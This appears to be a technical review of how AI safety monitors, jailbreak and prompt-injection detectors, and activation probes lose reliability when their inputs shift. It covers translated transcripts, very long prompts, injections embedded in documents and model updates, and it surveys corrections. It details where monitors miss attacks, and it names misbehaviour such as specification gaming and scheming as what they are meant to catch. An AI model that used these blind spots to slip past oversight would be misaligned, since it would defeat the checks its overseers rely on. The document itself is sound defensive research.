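The case for applying this method to AI monitors rests on analogy. Suppose a monitor built mainly on short English chats has to score a long Portuguese transcript from a coding agent. To calibrate that score individually, the developer would need a pool of labelled transcripts that included both harmful and benign ones from similar conditions, and a way to find them.

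The similarity measure must not depend on harmfulness, for the same reason that Ferrer and colleagues' measure must not depend on voices. A general-purpose text similarity measure would probably match a request for help making a nerve agent with other such requests, so the selection would consist almost entirely of harmful items, with few benign ones for comparison. A developer could instead train a model to recognise whether two items share a language, product, length and format, using both harmful and benign examples of each combination.

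Finding enough harmful items would be difficult. Voice researchers can get many pairs from a few people. Thirty speakers, each recorded once in both conditions, provide 30 same-speaker pairs and 870 different-speaker pairs. A monitor scores single items, so a minimum of 20 harmful examples would require 20 actual attacks under those conditions. A developer could translate known attacks into Portuguese and insert them into agent transcripts, but like a simulated codec, these would need checking against real examples. Changing the length is also harder with text. Ferrer and colleagues cut their calibration recordings into pieces of different durations to match each trial, and every piece still had the same speaker. Cutting a harmful transcript may remove the harmful part, so someone would have to label each piece again.

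Fitting a separate line for every item might also be too slow. Ferrer and colleagues note that if the conditions are limited in number and well represented, a system can fit a line for each in advance and look up the right one. This seems more practical for a monitor, which would then reject only items that don't belong to any known type of traffic.

The developer would also have to decide what to do with rejected items. Letting them through would give attackers an easy way around the monitor, because they could write a request in an unusual format to get it rejected. Having people review them all would be impractical at rejection rates close to those in the voice experiments. Even the 16% that Ferrer and colleagues' system rejected when it had matching data would be 160,000 items per million. A larger, more expensive monitor could check them first, but it would also need calibration data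 for those conditions. Before relying on rejection, a developer could repeat Ferrer and colleagues' test by removing one language or product from the calibration pool and checking whether the system then rejects items of that kind.

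## What happens to safety classifiers when their inputs change?

Forensic practitioners try to match their data to each case, but most research on safety classifiers measures what happens without matching. Researchers fix a threshold on one dataset, then change the benign traffic, the attacks, the input length or the monitored model. Often the classifier still scores most harmful items above most benign ones, but its error rates at the fixed threshold change several-fold, and a flag becomes much weaker evidence. The papers report error rates but not likelihood ratios, so the ratios below are calculated directly from those rates.

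### Real users instead of curated prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Four detectors read a language model's internal signals, and a simpler fifth measures how unusual the text is. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors, with the same thresholds, on benign prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot.

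One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% of these prompts when it monitored Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. A linear probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8%. On WildChat, the other collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise enough that chance alone could produce a rate of about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. MTK had a lower false-positive rate when its threshold was set on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts instead of Dolly prompts, so the kind of prompt was a bigger problem than the number.

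MTK's design probably made things worse. It scores a prompt by comparing it with stored examples, and 300 of its 800 benign examples come from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. A developer who sets a monitor's threshold on data that resemble its training data risks the same mistake.

On Llama-2, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve jailbreak families. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 19 at the nominal false-positive rate of 5%, but the ratio is about 4 at the measured rate of 23.6%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 1.9% to 0.4%. The absence of a flag loses much less evidential value, since its likelihood ratio only moves from about 1/27 to 1/22.

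Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat prompts brought the false-positive rate back to 5.4%, but average detection fell to 57%, so the ratio of detections to false positives was about 11. The ratio of 19 could not be achieved on this traffic, because the low threshold needed for its detection rate produced its false-positive rate only on Dolly.

Calibrating a safety classifier's probabilities doesn't prevent its false-positive rate from rising when its inputs change. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven models that judge whether images are safe. Two calibrated methods with a target false-positive rate of 5% averaged 17.4% and 19.5% when the researchers moved them to a different benchmark.

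Sometimes no threshold can separate harmless text from attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read, such as an email. Some detectors gave near-certain attack scores to harmless text about security that contained no such instructions. If harmless text scores as high as real attacks, any threshold that lets it through also lets those attacks through. The detectors may have learned to recognise words that often accompany injections, though *PIDS-Bench* did not test this explanation directly.

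### Why AUROC hides the change

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors. But if every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same while the share of benign items above a fixed threshold may increase tenfold.

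AUROC also counts every benign item equally, whereas a deployed monitor's threshold lies among the few benign items with the highest scores. Suppose every attack of some kind scores higher than 94% of benign items but lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is high, at 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign items catches none of these attacks, while one that flags 6% catches all of them.

On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add a suffix to a harmful request. But with the threshold reset on ToxicChat, it detected only 11.4% of SAA prompts, at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it would have detected all of them.

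On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but flagged only 0.2% of SAA prompts, compared with 3.2% of benign ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1/16 for an SAA attack versus a benign prompt, which makes it evidence against an SAA attack. MTK's average detection rate on Llama-3 was 74.2%, so an operator who saw only the averages would have no reason to suspect this.

A stricter threshold widens the gap between AUROC and detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for a 1% false positive rate, no detector that read internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although these detectors had mean AUROCs as high as 0.962.

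Adding examples of the missed attacks can reduce detection of other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and also reduced detection of SAA. A developer who adds examples of one attack family therefore needs to measure detection of every family again.

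All four monitored models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about monitors on current frontier models. But the arithmetic of thresholds is the same for any model, and the prompts in ToxicChat and WildChat came from real users.

### New attacks and confident misses

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) changed the attacks as well as the benign items when testing three released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign standalone prompts, then kept that threshold for emails and tables with an injected instruction at the end. Some instructions inserted harmful content, such as a scam, and others hijacked the task, for instance by making the model answer in another language. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a flag for each kind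 of injection.

| Detector | Standalone injection | Harmful instruction in a document | Hijacking instruction in a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 47 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 16 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents and a slightly smaller share of those with injections. With only 60 harmful and 150 hijacking instructions, it is hard to be sure that the true ratios are below 1, but a flag was clearly almost no evidence of an injection. Nobody could have predicted this from the first column, where ProtectAI-v2 was nearly the best of the three.

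Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. It missed 80.5% of hijacking instructions but flagged only about one harmless document in a thousand. A flag was therefore still strong evidence, but the absence of a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way. The model ranked the documents well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but its scores were too low for a threshold set on other data.

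Biswas's main result is about how confident detectors are when they miss attacks. Biswas measures this as "severity", the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's stated probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure it. The three detectors' thresholds largely explain this result. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack counts as missed only if p is below the threshold, so severity had to be above 0.97 whatever the detectors had learned.

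The scores of all the attacks, caught or missed, are more informative. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave harmful instructions in documents an average attack probability of 0.093. The correct label is 1, so Biswas reports a calibration error of 0.907 on attacks alone. The ordinary calibration error, which pools attacks and benign documents, was only 0.062.

Biswas proves that pooling can hide any number of confident misses if there are enough benign items. Suppose a test set of N items includes m attacks with stated probabilities near 0. These attacks fall into the lowest bins, along with the benign items that the detector scored correctly. Each missed attack raises the true share of attacks in its bin without raising the stated probability, so it adds at most 1/N to the weighted average of the gaps between the two. Together, the misses add at most m/N.

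Adding benign items increases N, the number of items, without correcting any misses. For example, ten missed attacks can add 0.1 to the pooled error among 100 items, but only 0.001 among 10,000. If the detector gave all ten a probability of 0, the error on those ten attacks alone is 1 in both cases. Cllr resists this dilution because it weights the two classes equally.

Prompt-Guard-2's pooled calibration error of 0.062 is only slightly lower than that of a detector that never detects anything. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so a detector that gave every document a probability of 0 would have a pooled error of 60/838, or 0.072.

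The error on attacks alone also depends on both calibration and discrimination. A detector that gave all 838 documents a probability of 7.2%, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated, yet its error on attacks alone would be 0.928. Prompt-Guard-2's error of 0.907 could therefore reflect bad calibration or bad discrimination. Its AUROC in this test was 0.894, so it separated attacks from harmless documents fairly well, and much of the problem was calibration. Scores above 0.004 had an average likelihood ratio of 5.4 in favour of an attack, but someone who read a score of 0.01 as a probability would conclude that the document was almost certainly safe. A developer could correct this with labelled documents of the same kind. On hijacking instructions the AUROC was only 0.625, so recalibration could help much less.

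### What later benchmarks add to the 2024 study

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early broad study of this problem, covering nine guard models and twelve datasets. Several of the models assigned 90% to 100% confidence to most of their predictions. On jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. On replies to jailbreaks, its calibration error ranged from 9.2% for replies written by the language model Qwen to 37.3% for those written by Koala.

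These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but one experiment is still useful because it tested whether a correction fitted on one dataset works on others. Liu and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's log-odds by a constant T and is equivalent to a calibration line with slope 1/T and no offset. They fitted T on a small benchmark and applied it to all the datasets. For the six models that classify prompts, the average calibration error fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and in one case it rose slightly.

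*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) got much better results by fitting T on half of a pool of items and testing it on the other half. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The two studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the fitted correction helped a lot on similar data and only a little on different data, as we would expect if it depends on the dataset.

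*Safety-Flag* also makes moderators easier to compare, because they all judge the same items. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and ran six general-purpose language models and four guard models on them. The table shows the results for two of the general-purpose models.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Pooled calibration error | Error on benign items | Error on harmful items |
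|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.730 | 0.030 |

OLMo had the lowest pooled error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it missed more harmful items than any of the others. This can happen because pooled error doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The classes were balanced, so dilution by a benign majority can't explain it. Llama's errors were mostly false alarms, and its flags had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, compared with 4.7 for OLMo's.

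The four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but some missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of them, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm while the benchmarks count many others. This resembles concept shift, since the test labels followed different rules from those the model had learned. Most of the models Hu tested are small and date from 2024, and all the items are short English texts.

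In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors for misbehaviour by AI systems rather than harmful content. They used 3,010 items, arranged in pairs. Each pair has one request and two responses, one with misbehaviour and one without, so a monitor can't do well just by recognising suspicious topics. The best monitors missed less than 10% of misbehaviour and the worst missed about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

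Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect insecure code. Training reduced its miss rate on new examples of insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%. But on coding tasks involving specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is checked instead of solving it, training raised the miss rate from 49% to 86%. A flag from the trained monitor had a likelihood ratio of about 33 for insecure code but only about 2.3 for specification gaming.

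The training mostly made the monitor less likely to flag unfamiliar misbehaviour. Its false-positive rate on the gaming tasks also fell from 35% to 6%, so a flag there was slightly stronger evidence than before training, when its likelihood ratio was about 1.5. The absence of a flag became weaker evidence, as its ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.91. Training on a larger set of 153,581 examples, which covered several kinds of misbehaviour but not specification gaming, still left a miss rate of 70%.

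### Longer inputs and other changes of format

A change in prompt length alone can make a probe miss most attacks, as Google found with its probes for Gemini. As described earlier, a probe that averages over all tokens missed almost every attack in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, had nearly the same problem, missing 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The long prompts contained close to a million tokens, mostly code. Even if the probe gives each irrelevant token very little weight, hundreds of thousands of them can probably outweigh the few that matter.

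One repair, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, uses only the highest-scoring token for each part of the probe, so that irrelevant text can't dilute the signal. Another averages the scores within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. The team also tried training the attention probe on long prompts, but trained all the other probes in the table only on short ones.

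| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | no false alarms |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 13 |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 79 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 84 |

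MultiMax nearly eliminated the misses but raised many more false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens, one often scores high. One version, with more parts, flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens makes the probe less sensitive to a single odd token. It worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which multiplied the resources needed for training by 22.

Before the repairs, the two averaging probes failed differently on long prompts. A flag from the simplest probe was almost worthless. The attention probe raised no false alarms, so its rare flags were still good evidence, but the absence of a flag was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.88, compared with 0.10 on short prompts. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the attention probe was working perfectly.

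These experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is much larger and more recent than most of the other models in this research. However, the long prompts were partly artificial. Kramár and colleagues made them by combining short requests with code repositories, and real attackers may hide requests in other ways. The repair also barely improved detection of attacks that develop gradually over a conversation. The probe with ten-token averages, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, missed 26% of those attacks.

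Length can also affect monitors that are language models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven of them on artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. Average performance across the seven declined smoothly as sessions got longer, although no individual monitor's did.

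Even a trivial change of format can alter the balance between a classifier's false alarms and misses. Hu's models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it pass. When Hu swapped the letters for four of the models on three benchmarks, that balance reversed in four of the twelve model-benchmark combinations. A developer who edits a monitor's prompt should therefore measure its error rates again.

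### A new model under an old probe

A probe's inputs also change whenever developers update the model it reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates. They used two small Qwen models to turn online comments into embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) and trained a simple classifier on them to detect toxic comments. They then added noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifier. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier's confidence was above 0.80 for 72% of its errors.

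If w is the classifier's weight vector, noise ε in the embedding adds w·ε to the score before the sigmoid. This pushes some items across the boundary but doesn't pull scores towards the middle, so the sigmoid still produces probabilities near 0 or 1 even when accuracy falls to chance. An operator who monitored only average confidence might not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

But the simulated change was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe noise of magnitude 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree. In their formula, each of the embedding's 896 coordinates receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The total noise therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, and rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. At a magnitude of 0.01, or about 17 degrees, AUROC dropped by less than 5%, so the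 classifier could be called fairly robust.

Another of Sahoo and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with their method. In one version of the experiment, they added the same small vector to every embedding and report that AUROC fell to about chance. But this change should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount, leaving their ranking, and therefore AUROC, almost unchanged. They also acknowledge in an appendix that their noise may not resemble the effect of real updates, and they list the size of real changes as unknown.

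Tests with actual updates found less severe damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then modified the models and tested the same probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left AUROC below 0.70 in about 14%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

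When Duan retrained the probes on the modified models, they recovered most of the lost performance. The information was usually still present in the activations, but not along the direction the old probe used. Sahoo and colleagues' random noise, by contrast, destroys information that retraining could not fully recover.

Duan's main criteria use AUROC, so they can't detect a change that moves all the scores together. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured that kind of change using pairs of public models in which one was an update of the other. Each probe had a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts before the update. In the first set of nine comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the second set, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these 11 comparisons. Duan's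 criteria did not identify any of the 18 probes as out of date.

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update. Since no monitor can detect more than 100% of attacks, the likelihood ratio of a flag can't exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate. That limit therefore fell from 99 to 6.6.

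## Which changes in traffic can be detected and corrected for?

Live traffic arrives without labels, so a monitor's operator sees only the inputs and their scores. If nothing else changed at the same time, the operator can use these to correct for a change in the base rate, and sometimes for a change in the mix of inputs. Unlabeled data is never enough to correct for a change in which inputs count as harmful. The operator often can't tell from scores alone which kind of shift has occurred, so each correction relies on an assumption that can't be tested properly without fresh labels.

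### Estimating a new base rate

Under prior shift the likelihood ratios stay correct, and the operator only has to replace the prior odds. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) describes a simple procedure for this using expectation-maximisation, a general method for estimation when some of the data is missing, in this case the labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the update in terms of probabilities. In terms of likelihood ratios, it has three steps.

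1. Start with a guess π for the base rate, such as the base rate in the calibration data.
2. Use π to turn each item's likelihood ratio into a probability of harm: p_i = π·LR_i / (π·LR_i + 1 − π).
3. Average these probabilities over all N items, π_new = (1/N) Σ p_i, and return to step 2 with the new value until it stops changing.

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful items and 10% of benign ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 2/9. If 10% of the stream is harmful, the monitor flags 17% of it. Starting from a guess that 50% is harmful, flagged items get an 89% probability of being harmful and the rest get 18%, for an average of 30% across the stream. Putting 30% back into step 2 gives 20%, then 16%, then 14%, and the estimate settles at 10%. The new prior odds are 1/9.

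Alexandari and colleagues prove that the quantity this procedure maximises has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck. In their experiments on image classification, the procedure worked best after a calibration step that included an offset for each class. Temperature scaling, which has no offset, left systematic errors in the probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the procedure finds the true base rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated and reasonably accurate on the new data. An operator without labels can't check either condition.

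If a monitor reports only flags, there is a shortcut, the Rogan–Gladen formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10% again.

Both methods assume that new harmful items score like the old harmful ones, and new benign items like the old benign ones. When harm is rare, even a small failure of this assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. For example, the Gemini probe flags 91.4% of attacks, 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. The table compares two changes in traffic that would have the same effect on the number of flags.

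| What changed | Attacks per 1,000 prompts | Share of prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.79% | 12% |
| Attacks became more common | 7.6 | 1.39% | 50% |
| Security questions grew from none to a tenth of benign prompts | 1 | 1.39% | 7% |

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 7.6 attacks per 1,000 in both of the last two rows. If the real cause was a rise in security questions, an operator who applied the correction would believe half the flags were right when 93% were wrong.

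The full scores provide a partial check on whether only the base rate has changed. Under such pure prior shift, the new score distribution must be a mixture of the old harmful and old benign distributions. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, points out that the usual correction presupposes such a mixture. If no mixing proportion fits the new scores, something other than the base rate has changed. A good fit is weaker evidence that only the base rate has changed, since new security questions might score much like a mixture of attacks and ordinary prompts.

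*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much depends on knowing the new proportions. It tested a system that routes users' requests by intent, not a safety classifier. A gate let the system answer only when its prediction seemed reliable enough, with a target of at least 90% correct answers. The researchers then raised the share of requests that fit no known intent to 30%.

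| Correction | Share of answers that were correct | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reweighting, with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Without any correction, only 75.3% of answers were correct. Reweighting with the true proportions met the target, but the system then refused to answer more than half of all requests. With estimated proportions, it answered more requests but missed the target. A real operator would have to use estimates, because nobody would know the true proportions without labelling some traffic.

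### Reweighting the calibration data

Under covariate shift, the old labelled items still have the right labels but occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each calibration item x a weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of such items in the calibration data and q(x) is their density in deployment. Suppose a set of 1,000 benign calibration prompts has 990 ordinary prompts and 10 security questions, and security questions then grow to a tenth of benign traffic. Each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and each security question gets a weight of 0.10/0.01, or 10. At the Gemini probe's error rates, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 0.76% to 1.30%, which is correct, and nobody had to label a new prompt. To recalibrate the likelihood ratios as well, the developer would multiply each item's penalty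 in the logistic regression by its weight.

Half of the corrected false-positive rate comes from ten prompts, which are far too few to measure a rate of 6.7%. If the calibration data had included no security questions, no weighting could have helped. Importance weighting, like forensic matching, therefore requires that some of the old data resemble the new items.

Real inputs don't come sorted into two types, so developers usually estimate the weights by training another classifier to tell calibration items from deployment items. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an item a probability d of coming from deployment, the item's weight is d/(1 − d). Training this classifier doesn't require labels for harm.

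### Conformal prediction

The same weights can also be used in conformal prediction, which reports a set of possible labels for each item. The sets are chosen to contain the correct label with a stated frequency, called the coverage. For 90% coverage with 99 labelled calibration items, it works as follows.

1. For each calibration item, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high value means that the classifier did badly on that item.
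2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new item, include every label for which 1 minus its stated probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, an item with a stated probability of harm of 0.8 gets the set {harmful}, and an item at 0.5 gets {harmful, benign}. With a threshold of 0.3, the second item's set would be empty. Both the two-label set and the empty set amount to abstention. The 90% guarantee holds on average, however bad the classifier is, as long as new items come from the same distribution as the calibration items.

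Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends the guarantee to covariate shift. It weights the sorted values and sets the threshold where the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, including the new item's weight. If deployment has more items that are hard to classify, the threshold rises and more sets contain both labels. The operator can rely on these sets as a sign of doubt, where single verdicts would be unreliable, but only if the weights are accurate.

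A coverage guarantee is also weak when harm is rare. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a system that always answers {benign} has 99.9% coverage but misses every harmful item. A developer would need to set a separate threshold for each class, which requires more harmful calibration items than most developers have.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried the weighted method on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller safety classifiers. For three of the four, the weighting had no effect because every calibration item received the same weight, the minimum of 0.1 that Leong allowed. Leong estimated the weights from embeddings with 768 to 4,096 dimensions, using only 300 calibration items. In that many dimensions, a simple classifier can perfectly separate a few hundred old items from the new ones, so it gives every calibration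 item almost no chance of belonging to the new traffic.

This failure is easy to miss. A common check on importance weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which drops when a few items carry most of the weight. Here it was 300, its maximum, which would normally be a very good sign.

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. On a collection of public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the target of 90%. With 128 dimensions, the collapse returned for both. In a control experiment on one of the smaller classifiers, Leong split a single body of data at random, so that there was no shift. The simple classifier still told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on its training items, but did barely better than chance on held-out items. This suggests that developers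 should test such a classifier on held-out items before using its weights.

The recovered coverage deserves some scepticism. All the calibration items were benign and all the shifted items were harmful, so this was not pure covariate shift and the theory behind the weights did not apply. Leong also did not measure how large the prediction sets became. A system that always answers {harmful, benign} has perfect coverage, and some of the improvement may have come from such answers.

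Conformal methods, which output a set of possible labels for each item, can fail in ways an operator would notice. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, took models calibrated to classify network traffic in one dataset and ran them on real traffic from another. The sets missed the correct label every time, even where the model's top guess was right for 78% of items. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, because the models were no longer confident enough for any label to pass the old threshold. An operator could notice that many empty sets without knowing the correct labels. But a model that was confidently wrong on new traffic would produce single-label sets that looked normal.

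### Why concept shift is invisible without labels

A monitor receives the same million prompts in two hypothetical worlds. Of these, 500 are requests about chemical X, 500 are requests about chemical Y, and the rest are harmless. In world A, the requests about X are harmful and those about Y are benign, while in world B the reverse is true. In both worlds, the developer has the same calibration data, which was labelled earlier, when X was the dangerous chemical.

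Every unlabelled quantity is identical in the two worlds, including the prompts' scores, embeddings, lengths and order of arrival. A method that uses only these and the old data must therefore give the same answer in both. Since the monitor is still correct in A but now wrong in B, either conclusion would be wrong in one of them. A cleverer algorithm or a larger sample can't help. Randomness can't either, because a randomised method would give each answer with the same probability in both worlds.

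Unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift, because they only provide information about P(x), and any P(x) is compatible with any P(y | x). Knowing the new base rate does not help either, since exactly 500 prompts are harmful in both worlds. Tasche makes the general point that the distribution of inputs and the overall share of positives are not enough to determine which inputs are positive.

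The argument shows only that a developer can't learn about the change from the inputs. A developer who rewrites a usage policy already knows about the change and can relabel old items under the new rules. The dangerous changes are the ones nobody decided on. For example, a published discovery might turn an ordinary chemical into a useful precursor for a weapon, so that requests that were harmless last month are harmful now, even though their wording is the same.

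The corrections for the other two kinds of shift need assumptions for the same reason. Alexandari and colleagues call adapting to new data intractable without an assumption about the shift. The base-rate correction requires P(x | y) to be fixed, and importance weighting requires P(y | x) to be fixed. If the mix of inputs has changed, both conditions can hold only in special cases, and unlabelled data can't always show which one fails.

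### What a shift alarm licenses

An operator can at least find out that *something* has changed. A common test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each possible score s, take the share of recent scores at or below s and the share of reference scores at or below s. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over s of | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

The monitoring system recalculates D each time a new score replaces the oldest one in a sliding window, and raises an alarm when D passes a threshold.

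Leong tested this on the same four classifiers, with streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests, Singlish text or public jailbreaks. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the change and a control stream with no change set off no alarm. The system met that standard in 86.8% of 800 runs. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after about 40 shifted prompts on average. The delay ranged from 24 prompts for one of the smaller classifiers on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, and the failures were all false alarms, either before the change or on the control stream.

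These results make the method look better than it is, because the shifted collections were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all benign. In effect, Leong abruptly replaced harmless traffic with attacks, but real attackers seldom take over a whole stream. When Leong simulated partial changes, the test detected at least 80% of them only once shifted prompts made up 20% of the stream. If attacks normally make up 1 prompt in 1,000, they could become a hundred times as common and still make up only 10% of the stream.

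A larger window would make smaller changes detectable. When the window and the reference each hold 100 scores, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about one time in twenty. With 100,000 scores each, that threshold falls to 0.006, but a test that sensitive would also react to the difference between a weekday and a weekend. Large companies have enough traffic for such windows, so their problem is more likely to be alarms about changes that don't matter than missed changes.

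Leong found a similar pattern in a test on mixed traffic. With a threshold set on prompts from one source, the false-alarm rate was 4.3%. It rose to 23.4% on harmless traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on representative mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. However, Leong tested only one classifier and first removed every prompt that it scored above 0.5, which excluded 62% of the creative writing. Unfiltered traffic might have produced more false alarms.

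A single conversation can be novel without being harmful. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on a restricted set of harms and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour it had never seen, such as scheming and extreme sycophancy. They then added a detector that measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training conversations, which raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8%. But the combined system also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a higher rate than its average for the misbehaviour it was meant to detect. The guard model alone had flagged none of these Swahili conversations.

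Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false-positive rate to 7.6% without reducing the detection of misbehaviour. Someone had to read those conversations to confirm that they were harmless.

An alarm is therefore good evidence that the inputs have changed, but it provides very little evidence about how reliable the verdicts are and doesn't indicate the direction of any error. In the Gemini example, the same rise in flags could mean that flags had become four times as likely to be right or only about half as likely. Raising the threshold in response might let many attacks through, while lowering it might overwhelm reviewers with security questions.

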